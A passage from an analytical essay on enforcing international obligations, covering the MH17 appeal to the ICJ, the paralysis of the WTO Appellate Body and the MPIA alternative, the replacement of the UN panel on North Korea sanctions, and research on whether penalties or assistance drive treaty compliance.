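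Foysal (2025), in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, expects the ICJ to re-examine both the facts and the law, which it has never done in an appeal from the ICAO Council. Earlier appeals dealt only with preliminary objections, and the Council had given no reasons that the judges could review. Foysal still thinks the ICJ should defer somewhat to the Council on whether the investigators' reports are reliable, so that the Council's hearing is more than a preliminary step. That deference is hard to justify, because the Council's members are government representatives who vote as states and have no special skill in weighing forensic evidence. The ICJ would do better to follow its practice in the Bosnian case and give weight to what the Dutch judges found after a trial.

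Russia's strongest argument could be about attribution. Russia is responsible for its own army's actions, but if separatists fired the missile, the ICJ would probably ask whether Russia had effective control of that operation, which is a stricter test than control of the area. No court has identified the crew. The ICJ did not examine the supply of the missile in an earlier case, which Ukraine brought under a treaty on terrorist financing, because it held in January 2024 that "funds" in that treaty did not include weapons.

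The appeal has already helped Russia in one respect, because the Chicago Convention suspends such a decision until the ICJ has ruled. In November 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said the decision was frozen and the case had reached the merits stage, according to *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ. The ministry said it had nine grounds of appeal and accused the Council of rejecting a full international investigation for political reasons.

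If the ICJ upholds the decision and Russia still refuses to negotiate, the Netherlands and Australia could go to the Security Council, but Russia has a veto there. They would have a better chance in ICAO's Assembly, which must suspend the voting power of any member found in default under the treaty's rules on disputes.

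## How one member stopped the WTO Appellate Body

One WTO member, the United States, stopped the Appellate Body by refusing to agree to new appointments, and the body has had no judges since 2020. A government that loses a WTO case can still appeal to it, and the ruling against that government then never takes effect. Russia's appeal over MH17 has also suspended the decision against it, but the ICJ has judges who will eventually rule.

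### Automatic rulings, appointments by consensus

Before 1995, a trade panel's ruling took effect only if all governments agreed, including the one that had lost. The WTO's founders replaced this with reverse consensus, under which a ruling takes effect unless every member objects. Even the winner would have to object, so in practice nobody can block a ruling. A dispute goes through five stages:

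1. The complainant asks for talks. If they fail after 60 days, it can request a panel, and the accused government can delay the panel by only one meeting.
2. The panel establishes the facts and rules on the law.
3. Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which has 90 days to decide.
4. The Dispute Settlement Body, in which all 166 members sit, adopts the result by reverse consensus.
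5. If the loser does not comply within a reasonable time, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually with higher tariffs. Only a unanimous membership could refuse, though arbitrators limit the tariffs to the value of the lost trade.

The Appellate Body has seven seats, and three of its judges hear each appeal. The Dispute Settlement Body appoints judges for four years and can reappoint them once. Both decisions require ordinary consensus, so a single objection leaves a seat empty. WTO members also can't adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending. That rule is sensible when a court is working, but with fewer than three judges, the appeal stays pending indefinitely.

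The drafters could have kept the Appellate Body running by adopting either of two ICJ rules. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect ICJ judges by majority vote, with no veto, and judges stay in office until their successors arrive. The WTO's founding agreement allows majority votes when consensus fails, but the rules on disputes require consensus for the Dispute Settlement Body's decisions. Lawyers disagree about whether members could get around that requirement by voting in another WTO body, and members have never tried.

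### The American complaints

American governments of both parties have criticised the Appellate Body for more than twenty years. The fullest statement of their criticism is the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020). Its central argument is that the United States consented to the system on the condition that rulings would not add to or diminish members' rights and obligations. A parliament can change a law that a national court has misread, while WTO members can correct a misreading by a three-quarters majority. They have never done so, and a government that gained from the mistake has no reason to give up that gain in negotiations. A mistake by three judges could therefore bind every member for decades, including those that took no part in the case.

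The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* summarises some of the defences, including a lack of resources and the vagueness of the treaties. The table lists the main procedural complaints and the replies to them.

| Subject | The American complaint | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | The 90-day limit has no exceptions, but the judges have routinely missed it since 2011, sometimes by many months | Appeals became larger and the Appellate Body had few staff |
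| Expired terms | Judges finished cases after their terms had ended, though only members can extend a term | The practice dates from 1996 and saves starting a case again; ICJ judges also finish their cases |
| Facts | Appeals cover only law, but the judges reviewed facts, including the meaning of a country's own laws | Law and fact are often hard to separate |
| Precedent | Judges told panels to follow earlier appeal rulings unless they had "cogent reasons" not to, a test found in no WTO agreement | Governments need similar cases to have similar results |

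The complaint about deadlines is the most convincing of these. The text is clear, and the judges stopped even consulting the parties before missing a deadline. Delay also hurts the winner, because the WTO's remedies don't cover past losses. However, the United States itself made the later delays worse by keeping seats empty.

The complaint about precedent is weaker. Comerma, a trade researcher in Brussels, cites research in *Litigating Rivalry* (2026) showing that past rulings make governments significantly more likely to settle new disputes early. If each panel started afresh, governments would be less able to predict who would win and would have more reason to keep litigating.

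#### The fight over import duties

Much of the American anger is about trade remedies, the extra duties that a country may impose on imports that are unfairly cheap, subsidised or arriving in a sudden surge. The United States uses them heavily. The most bitter dispute was over "zeroing", the method that WTO judges had identified from American computer code.

Suppose a foreign company sells a machine for $100 at home. In the United States it sells one for $90 and another for $110. On average it is not selling too cheaply, so the margin should be

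(10 − 10) ÷ 200 = 0 per cent

American officials counted the cheap sale as $10 of dumping but the expensive one as zero:

(10 + 0) ÷ 200 = 5 per cent

The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing. USTR argues that no text forbids it, and that the WTO's anti-dumping agreement expressly allows more than one permissible interpretation. This is a strong argument, particularly because several panels had accepted some forms of zeroing before the Appellate Body overruled them. Still, zeroing can lead to a finding of dumping where the average price shows none, which is hard to reconcile with the agreement's requirement of a fair comparison.

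Another dispute was about attribution. WTO rules limit subsidies from a government or a "public body". The United States wants that term to include any entity a government controls, such as a Chinese state-owned bank or steelmaker. The Appellate Body required the entity to possess or exercise governmental authority, which resembles the test that the 2001 articles on state responsibility apply to firms with public powers. This reading fits general international law better, but it makes state subsidies much harder to prove in an economy where the government works through companies.

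USTR also complains that members had filed 155 disputes against the United States by early 2020, and that up to about 90 per cent of those pursued had ended in a finding against it. USTR calculates from this that the United States receives five to six adverse findings a year. That figure is right only if nearly all 155 disputes reached a ruling, but many WTO disputes end earlier. Defendants also normally lose a high share of cases because governments tend to bring cases they expect to win, and the United States has itself won most of the cases it brought.

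*Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020), published on a trade-law blog, called USTR's report sophomoric and accused the agency itself of chronically breaking WTO rules. The charge of hypocrisy has some merit, but it does not settle whether the judges exceeded their powers.

Jennifer Hillman, a former Appellate Body member, gave a more balanced view in testimony to the Senate Finance Committee (2020). She described a strong dispute system alongside much weaker arrangements for negotiating and monitoring trade rules. That imbalance probably explains the conflict better than any judge's personal failings. When WTO members could not agree on new rules, they brought their disagreements to the dispute system, and the judges had to apply vague texts that nobody could update.

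### From seven judges to none

In 2011 the Obama administration declined to support a second term for Hillman, the American judge. In 2016 it went further and blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge, Seung Wha Chang, over his rulings. Members filled Chang's seat later that year. Starshinova (2023), in *Is the MPIA a Solution to the WTO Appellate Body Crisis*, quotes a reminder that these actions came before Donald Trump's presidency and that Democrats have often held the American concerns more strongly than Republicans. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment.

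| Date | What happened | Judges left |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | Two terms had ended and one judge had resigned | 4 |
| September 2018 | The United States refused a second term for the judge from Mauritius | 3 |
| 10 December 2019 | The terms of the Indian and American judges ended | 1 |
| 30 November 2020 | The term of the last judge, from China, ended | 0 |

Other members tried to resolve the American complaints before the deadline. David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a decision confirming that appeals must finish within 90 days, that the meaning of national law is a question of fact, and that rulings do not create precedent. The United States rejected it in December 2019, saying that members first had to understand why the Appellate Body had ignored existing rules, since the judges could ignore new ones too. That worry was reasonable, but it is hard to see what wording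 could have addressed it.

The Biden administration continued the blockade, as has the second Trump administration. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reported the hundredth refusal in September 2026. By 24 November there had been 102, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Colombia presented the latest proposal on behalf of 132 members, about 80 per cent of the membership. The American delegate recalled 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019 and said the Appellate Body should not return to full operation while reform talks continued.

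Colombia answered that the rules oblige members to fill vacancies as they arise. The United States has no good reply, because it insisted that "90 days" means 90 days and so can hardly treat the sentence on vacancies as optional.

### Fewer complaints and appeals into the void

The number of new disputes fell sharply after 2019. The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) counts 615 from 1995 to the end of 2022, including eight in that last year. Broken down by period and extended to 2025, the WTO's figures are:

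| Period | New disputes | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2009 | 402 | 27 |
| 2010–2019 | 191 | 19 |
| 2020–2025 | 51 | 8.5 |

In *Things Have Changed*, Bown and Mavroidis (2024) thought the chance of an endless appeal must have discouraged complainants in 2022. They called it the year with the fewest disputes ever, but members filed fewer in 2020, only five. The chance of an endless appeal plausibly did discourage complainants, but it can't explain the whole fall in filings. Filings had been declining since the WTO's early years, and there were only eight in 2011, when the Appellate Body was fully staffed. The pandemic also disrupted 2020.

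Complaints have since recovered a little. MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026) reports 10 complaints in 2024 and 13 in 2025. Six of the 2025 complaints concerned the Trump administration's tariffs, according to the trade-law blog post *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026). Those complainants must have known that the United States could block a binding ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. They may have wanted a public ruling or a stronger position in negotiations, so a filing no longer shows that a government expects a binding result.

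Lawyers call an appeal to the empty court an "appeal into the void". By April 2025 losing governments had appealed 32 panel rulings this way, 11 of them in cases against the United States, according to WTO figures in the encyclopedia article *Appellate Body*. As Lester, a trade lawyer, points out in a paper on the interim arrangements, this means governments can again block rulings, as they could before the 1995 reform.

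After losing a case over its restrictions on nickel ore exports, Indonesia appealed to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear appeals. It did so even though the EU had offered to have arbitrators hear the appeal, as EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026) recounts. The United States did the same after a panel found in January 2026 that American tax credits favouring domestic products broke WTO rules. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*, which reproduces a WTO news item, reports the American appeal in its account of the meeting where the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time.

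*Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), an analysis for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, describes this appeal as exposing the central contradictions of WTO reform. The appeal also weakens the American position, because a government with a principled objection to the Appellate Body could accept panel rulings without appeal or agree to arbitration. The United States has sometimes let rulings stand, including one over its duties on Spanish olives, after which WTO members authorised the EU to retaliate. But in cases that matter more to it, it has kept the option of blocking a ruling by appealing to a body that can no longer hear the case.

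Other disputes face long delays. Third World Network describes a case that Chinese Taipei, the WTO's name for Taiwan, won against India in April 2023 over tariffs on technology goods. The two sides have repeatedly asked members to postpone adopting the ruling while they talk, most recently until at least October 2026. China and Türkiye are doing the same with a July 2026 ruling on electric vehicles. The American delegation noted in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) that either side in this kind of arrangement can still appeal before the ruling is adopted. The winner is therefore negotiating with a government that can cancel the ruling's effect at any time by appealing.

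#### What the counts leave out

Even when the Appellate Body was working, it did not guarantee compliance. In November 2026 the United States was still reporting on its progress in a steel case that Japan won in 2001. Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026) found eight long-unimplemented rulings on the agenda of the October meeting.

The larger difficulty is that governments choose which cases to bring. Comerma collected 327 disputes against the EU, the United States, China and Russia, and describes WTO litigation as selective enforcement rather than a full count of violations. Governments are more likely to sue when a well-organised industry wants them to, when they have the lawyers and markets to make a threat credible, and around elections. The 165 complaints against the United States and 11 against Russia therefore don't show that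 the United States broke the rules fifteen times as often. Russia also joined the WTO only in 2012 and has a much smaller market.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects the figures. Suppose that in one year governments commit 20 violations serious enough to justify a complaint. In 12 cases the government at fault has agreed to arbitration, and in the other eight it would appeal into the void. If the injured governments file complaints in all 12 of the first group but only two of the second, the record shows 14 complaints and two appeals into the void. Neither figure includes the six cases in which the injured government filed no complaint, though it has no remedy either. *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, a study of the rulings appealed into the void between 2020 and 2022, warned in any case that there were too few to support definite conclusions.

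### Arbitration among the willing

In 2020 the EU, China and other members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It uses an existing clause in the WTO's rules that lets two governments send a dispute to arbitration. Participants promise in advance to send any appeal in a dispute between them to three arbitrators from a pool of ten, and to accept the result. The award doesn't need approval from other WTO members, so the United States can't block it.

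Cambodia became the 62nd participant in the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) in September 2026, and the participants together account for 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Japan, Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom belong. The list of participants in MPIA members' *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) does not include the United States, India, Indonesia, South Korea or Türkiye.

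A binding appeal may look attractive to a government before a dispute, when it doesn't know whether it will win or lose. Once a panel has ruled against it, it does better to block the ruling by appealing to an Appellate Body that cannot hear the case. In 2019 Indonesia and Viet Nam agreed that neither would do this in a steel dispute, but Indonesia made no such promise to the EU over nickel. Agreements like the one with Viet Nam are easy to make, but each covers a single dispute and leaves no way to correct a panel's mistakes.

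In a presentation on the MPIA's record, Grespan counts only two appeals and one similar case between the EU and Türkiye, with the EU a main party in all three. The first MPIA award, in 2022, went mostly against Colombia's duties on frozen chips from Europe, and the second, in 2025, went against China over its patent injunctions. Three appeals in six years is a small sample, but several participants also settled or accepted panel rulings without appealing. The promise to arbitrate may have encouraged this, since losers could no longer block a ruling by appealing to an Appellate Body that doesn't hear cases.

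The arrangement also addresses some American complaints. Arbitrators have 90 days to rule unless the parties agree to more, and they may address only the issues necessary to resolve the dispute. *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement* (2025) expresses hope that all WTO members will eventually join the arrangement and considers how reform proposals could improve it in the meantime.

The MPIA still has one of the Appellate Body's weaknesses. Participants choose the arbitrators by consensus, as *MPIA Update* (2025) reports, so a disgruntled participant could try to block the pool's renewal. The first renewal, in June 2025, went smoothly. The MPIA also can't help a country in a dispute with the United States, which is where many exporters most need help. Since 2021, EU law has allowed the European Commission to retaliate when a losing government appeals to the defunct Appellate Body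 and refuses arbitration. Few other members have a large enough market for such a threat to work.

### Reform talks in late 2026

In June 2022 ministers set a goal of having a fully working dispute system by 2024, which they missed. *WTO reform talks from 2022* (Trade β Blog, 2026) reports agreement only on helping developing countries use the system, with differences remaining even there. The ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 produced nothing meaningful on reform in general. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, by Lari-Williams, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, describes dispute settlement as a "footnote" at the conference.

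Kanth (2026) reported in *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* that talks on reforming dispute settlement resumed in June. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) reports that members agreed in September that they needed to relearn the system's history, and that the United States objected in October to the chair summarising members' views. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

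Participants at an October session discussed making panel rulings final. This would immediately stop losing parties from blocking rulings by appealing to a body that no longer functions, and it would answer the American objection to a powerful appeal court. It would also leave panels' mistakes uncorrected. The appeal in the hormone dispute showed that these can be serious, such as appointing experts to review criticism of the experts' own work. Most members would still be better off with a final ruling from a fallible panel than with one that the loser can block. But the change needs consensus, and the United States would be giving up a way to block rulings that it used as recently as February.

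### The panel on North Korea and its replacement

A single state also ended the UN's main source of evidence on North Korea. The Security Council has imposed sanctions on the country since 2006 over its nuclear weapons programme. In 2009 it set up a panel of experts to investigate violations and report to the Council. Like the joint mechanism on Syria, the panel needed regular renewal. It was looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons when Russia vetoed its extension on 28 March 2024. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

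The sanctions remain in force, since lifting them would take a new resolution that other permanent members could veto. The Council's sanctions committee also still exists. Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026) reproduces a UN notice showing that the committee amended an entry in November 2026. But the committee no longer has its own investigators.

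Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea, Japan and Germany, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024 to continue the work. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that North Korea had between 35,600 and 101,280 workers in at least 17 countries, mostly China and Russia, and that they earned it $450 million to $800 million in 2025. UN resolutions required every country to send such workers home by 2019. The team also reports that Russia disguised some of them as students and that others were making military drones at a factory in Tatarstan.

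The upper estimate of the number of workers is almost three times the lower, so the figure "101,280" is more precise than the evidence supports. The team uses public sources, which readers can check, and information from the participating governments, which readers have to take on trust. It says it cannot independently verify all the media reports it uses, but states "high confidence" in its conclusions.

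Before publication, the team warned 35 countries and gave them a chance to respond, which is good practice. But the team printed only the replies that contained new, substantive information or described action taken, so an accused government that simply disputed the evidence might not see its answer in print. Publishing every reply, at least in an annex, would be fairer.

The MSMT has less access than the UN panel had, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Security Council resolutions urged all states to cooperate with the panel, which gave it a basis for sending questions to any government. The MSMT has no such mandate. However, the panel could not inspect a factory in China or Russia without permission either, and both countries had nationals among its eight experts. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the panel to change a report that implicated Russians. The MSMT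 has no Russian member, so it can criticise Russia without having to negotiate the wording with one.

It is also unclear how much the panel's closure changed North Korea's behaviour. Its banned coal exports have rebounded without UN oversight, according to a human rights group quoted in AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). But the trade runs through China and Russia, and the panel never had the power to stop a ship. Those two governments' willingness to enforce the sanctions probably mattered more than the panel's reports.

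The damage to legitimacy is greater. *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings* (Hou, 2026) reports that North Korea has dismissed the MSMT as an American-backed "ghost group". North Korea's view counts for little because it would reject any monitor, but a neutral government in Africa or Asia may also wonder why all eleven participants are allies or close partners of the United States. The MPIA has more legitimacy because China joined it voluntarily and then had to answer an award against it, whereas no state that the MSMT accuses has accepted the MSMT's authority.

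The team's reports do reach governments already willing to act. In October 2026 the eleven participants and the EU welcomed new American, Australian and European sanctions over North Korean hacking and overseas labour, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). Recruiting a few countries outside the American alliance system would make the findings harder for other governments to dismiss, though China and Russia would still decide what happens to most of the overseas workers.

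## What studies show about penalties and compliance

Several governments in these cases suffered a penalty and carried on anyway. Syria lost its vote at the OPCW, UN sanctions returned against Iran, and Europe put up with American tariffs for years rather than admit hormone-treated beef. These cases don't show that penalties fail in general, because other governments may have kept the rules for fear of similar penalties. Lawyers and political scientists have argued since the early 1990s about how much compliance comes from that fear.

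### Help or punishment

The classic case for help comes from two American lawyers who had both served in government, Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*. They argued that governments seldom set out to break a treaty. A government signs treaties that suit it, its officials follow rules out of habit, and reopening the decision every year would waste their time. Chayes and Chayes traced most apparent breaches to other causes:

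- **Ambiguity.** The trade rules of the time banned import quotas. The Nixon administration instead got Japanese steelmakers to limit their own sales "voluntarily", and lawyers could argue either way about whether this broke the rules.
- **Lack of capacity.** Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report data. Most of the others were developing countries without the necessary expertise.
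- **Time.** Changing an industry takes years, so a snapshot can make a government look worse than it is.

If Chayes and Chayes are right, clear rules, technical help and openness should achieve more than sanctions, which are costly and hard to organise. Treaties also do not need perfect compliance. Chayes and Chayes compared them to American highways, where police tolerate an average speed perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit.

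One of their examples of tolerance also supports the case for penalties. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, 700 km from the nearest border, although a 1972 treaty required such radars to stand on the edge of the country. The United States stayed in the treaty and kept talking, and the Soviets eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. But the United States had also made progress on future arms agreements conditional on the radar's removal, which looks a lot like a penalty.

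The main reply came from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was generally high but doubted that this showed penalties were unnecessary. Governments may comply without the threat of penalties because they avoid treaties that they would be tempted to break.

Downs and colleagues therefore wanted to compare treaties by "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Many treaties that states comply with are shallow by this measure. SALT II, a 1979 arms agreement between the superpowers, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the early cuts in CFC emissions came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol.

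One weakness of the argument is that nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty. The START agreement cut strategic nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent and had no provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues admit that this looks deep, but suggest that the collapse of the Soviet Union had changed what Moscow wanted anyway. That may be true, but a critic could explain away almost any treaty's success the same way.

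Chayes and Chayes's theory also fits some cases poorly. The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, a treaty on air pollution, set clear limits and gave governments about ten years to meet them, but countries with more political capacity complied no better than others.

### What a penalty has to outweigh

The case for enforcement is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a treaty limits the size of training runs in Arland, the invented country, and the limit is close to what Arland's companies planned anyway. Breaking it would gain the country only $10 million. Inspectors have a one in four chance of catching a breach, and the penalty is $100 million. The expected cost of cheating is

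0.25 × $100 million = $25 million

Arland does better to comply. An observer would see a perfect record and no penalties, and might conclude that penalties were unnecessary.

Now suppose governments tighten the limit until breaking it would gain Arland $200 million. The same penalty no longer deters anyone. The smallest one that would is

penalty = gain ÷ chance of detection = $200 million ÷ 0.25 = $800 million

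If a veto or a hostile majority also blocks half of all penalties, the penalty needed doubles to $1.6 billion. Better inspections that raised the chance of detection to one in two would halve the penalty needed, so the openness that Chayes and Chayes recommend is valuable under either theory.

Downs and colleagues made the same point with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs for a time. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including an interest rate of 5 per cent.

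Both calculations assume a government that weighs its options and can control what happens on its territory. If Arland's ministry has no inspectors and doesn't know what its companies are doing, an $800 million penalty would punish the country without preventing the breach. So the two theories can both be right about different breaches, with help suited to governments that can't comply and penalties to those that choose not to.

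### Trade rulings and retaliation

The WTO's public rulings should make it a good place to test penalties, but the retaliation it authorises is weak by design. Bown and Reynolds (2017) explain that, in economic theory, retaliation at the WTO's limit should just cancel the offender's gain from better terms of trade. In Arland's terms, the penalty roughly equals the gain and starts only after the country has been caught, lost its case and still refused to comply.

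A government can therefore protect an industry for a few years with little penalty. Spilker (2012) notes that losing governments can also delay compliance. The United States put tariffs on steel in March 2002 and lifted them in December 2003, after it had lost at the WTO and European retaliation was about to begin. The threat of retaliation probably persuaded it to lift the tariffs, but steelmakers had already had 21 months of protection.

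One of two ways researchers have measured compliance is to read the record of each case. In *Book and WTO Dispute Data*, Peritz describes a database of disputes that the accused government lost, which records whether, when and how the government changed its policy. Peritz's main finding is that governments comply less when more people in domestic politics have the power to block a change. *The Supply Side of Compliance with the WTO* similarly reports that the United States complied more often and faster when the president's administration could act alone than when Congress had to pass a law.

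The other way to judge compliance is to look at trade. According to an abstract on the blog Summary, Judgment, Peritz used a method called synthetic control to estimate what trade would have been without the ruling, and counted a government as complying if actual trade rose above that estimate. This is a useful check on governments that change a law but replace it with another barrier. But trade also moves for other reasons, and a genuine reform may come too late to bring buyers back.

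Chaudoin, Kucik and Pelc found in *Do WTO disputes actually increase trade?* that disputes did not increase the accused country's imports of the products at issue, apart from narrow effects that depended on the dispute's outcome and subject. Their data covered imports by country, product and year from 1995 to 2010, according to *Do WTO Disputes Increase Trade?* (2013), a post on a trade-law blog. The two results are compatible if rulings restore trade in some countries and not in others.

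Neither result settles the argument about help and punishment. Squatrito's (2024) review of Peritz's book *Delivering on Promises* was not convinced that governments that hold out are being opportunistic. A government that uses every appeal may be trying to delay, or it may believe it is right. A divided parliament may also make compliance difficult for ministers who want it, which is closer to a lack of capacity than to opportunism.

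Evidence on retaliation itself is thinner, because few disputes get that far. Taylor's *Beyond Retaliation* studies them as individual cases. Limenta's *WTO Retaliation* (2025) questions the usual assumption that retaliation is meant to bring about compliance and does so. The results are mixed. Europe kept its hormone ban despite American tariffs. But in December 2015, arbitrators approved about $1 billion a year in Canadian and Mexican retaliation against US rules on labelling the origin of beef and pork, and Congress repealed the rules within two weeks, before either country had imposed a tariff.

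Market size affects how credible such a threat is. When developing countries brought cases, those that bought more of the accused country's exports gained more access to its market over the next three years.

### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), founded by the G7, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Three times a year it publishes a "grey list" of countries that have serious weaknesses but are working with it to fix them. The list doesn't restrict any transaction, but banks and investors may charge more, ask more questions or leave, because dealing with a listed country brings extra work and risk.

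The best-known estimate of the cost of gray-listing comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. Kida and Paetzold used quarterly data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Because many factors affect capital flows, they used a statistical method called lasso to select, from 2,842 candidate variables, those that predicted either the flows or the listing. After controlling for these, they found that listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4.6 to 10.5.

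That figure is a share of quarterly GDP, although people often quote it as a share of annual GDP. A country that produces $10 billion a quarter would lose about $760 million of inflows in each quarter around the listing, which is still a large loss for a penalty that nobody formally imposes.

The estimate also depends on the period chosen. It falls to 4.8 per cent with a window of one quarter either side of the announcement, and rises to 8.2 per cent with four quarters. Only 28 listed countries had enough data for the main model, and quarters around a listing made up about 0.7 per cent of the observations. Earlier studies had mostly found small effects or none.

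A newer study published by the Inter-American Development Bank, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), gives a much lower figure. Using data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list, it estimates that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, at most a third of the IMF estimate. Lagarda and Verastegui also tested for a sudden change when the list was published and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that the list itself matters, because a country's underlying weaknesses don't change overnight. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after leaving the list.

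A costly penalty may not be effective. The political scientist Julia Morse has found that the list led more states to pass laws against terrorist financing, which is the most direct evidence that governments respond to it. But Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their results don't show less money laundering. Some money may have moved to informal channels or cryptocurrency. They also cite researchers who argue that listing can trap poor countries in a cycle of superficial reforms.

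### Suspending the wildlife trade

CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, has a harsher tool. Its Standing Committee can recommend that all members stop trading some or all listed species with a country. The treaty's text does not provide for this measure, which members developed through their own resolutions. They have used it against at least 43 states since 1985.

The usual grounds for suspension are modest, such as failing to pass a wildlife law or to send in annual reports. Thailand passed a new law within about a year of being suspended in 1991, and the committee then lifted the suspension. Both theories can explain why countries meet such demands. Countries often miss reports because they lack staff, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, but a report also takes little work to write, so a moderate penalty can outweigh the effort.

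The evidence consists mostly of such cases, without a comparison group of similar countries that were not suspended. The evidence on whether suspensions protect animals is even weaker, since a country can pass a good law and do little about poachers, and much illegal trade continues under CITES.

Voigt and Scanlon counted 31 recommended suspensions in force when they wrote, all against developing countries. Weak administration in those countries probably explains much of the pattern, but rich countries also find it easier to avoid a suspension. The committee did recommend one against Italy in 1992, so rich members can be penalised.

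### Canada leaves the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had one of the strongest compliance systems of any environmental treaty. It limited industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008–2012, and a ten-member "enforcement branch" judged whether each country had stayed within its limit. For every tonne over the limit, a country had to give up 1.3 tonnes of its allowance for the next period.

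The penalty was more like a loan than a fine, since the extra 30 per cent, spread over five years, amounted to interest of about 5.4 per cent a year. The borrower could also negotiate the size of its next allowance, or refuse to accept one.

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but they rose well above that level. In December 2011 the government announced it would leave the treaty, saying the target would cost about $14 billion to meet. Withdrawal needed a year's notice, as it will at WAICO, and took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the period ended. The enforcement branch could apply the 1.3-fold penalty only after experts had checked the final figures, so it never had a case against Canada for missing the target.

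The Canadian example shows that a penalty has little effect if the offender can leave the treaty before it applies. It is weaker evidence that penalties drive governments out of treaties. Canada's government disliked the Protocol anyway, because the United States had stayed out and China had no emissions limit. But the prospect of the penalty can't have made staying more attractive.

All 36 countries that kept their Kyoto Protocol limits to the end of the first period met them, nine with the help of permits bought elsewhere. This record closely fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that compliance is often high because agreements require little change. Emissions in Russia and much of eastern Europe had collapsed with their industries in the 1990s, so their limits required almost no further cuts. Canada, which would have missed its limit, had withdrawn. Japan, Russia and New Zealand then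 declined limits for the second period, and the amendment that created that period came into force only on its last day, 31 December 2020.

The enforcement branch had more success with a different penalty. It barred Greece, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania from trading emission permits because of faults in their emission records, and all five regained the right after correcting them. Several of these countries had surplus permits to sell, so the penalty cost them money immediately. Experts could also help the countries correct their records.

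The Paris Agreement, Kyoto's successor, gave up this kind of enforcement. Voigt and Scanlon describe a committee that can recommend an action plan or, as a last resort, publish findings of fact. They expect governments to respond out of concern for their reputation.

### What the data leave out

A compliance rate can be badly misleading when countries choose whether to join and when to leave, as Kyoto's perfect score shows. Selective use of WTO complaints has a similar effect. If governments file complaints mainly when they expect the loser to comply, the rate of compliance with rulings will overstate how well governments follow the rules.

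Penalties can look less effective than they are when they are imposed only on the governments least willing to comply. Suppose 100 governments lose a ruling and 80 comply at once. Another 15 comply when the winner threatens tariffs. The winner imposes tariffs on the last five, and one of them complies. A researcher who studies only the tariffs will report a success rate of 20 per cent, although threats and tariffs together moved 16 of the 20 governments that did not comply at first.

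Undetected breaches are the hardest to account for. China's unreported CFC-11 production, for example, did not appear in any count of violations. A treaty with poor inspections may have an excellent record only because breaches go undetected, and its record may get worse when the inspections improve. Chayes and Chayes held that nobody can verify the general level of compliance. That is too pessimistic about narrow questions, such as whether inflows drop when the FATF publishes its list, but it is a good reason to be cautious about any overall compliance percentage.

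### Penalties with evidence behind them

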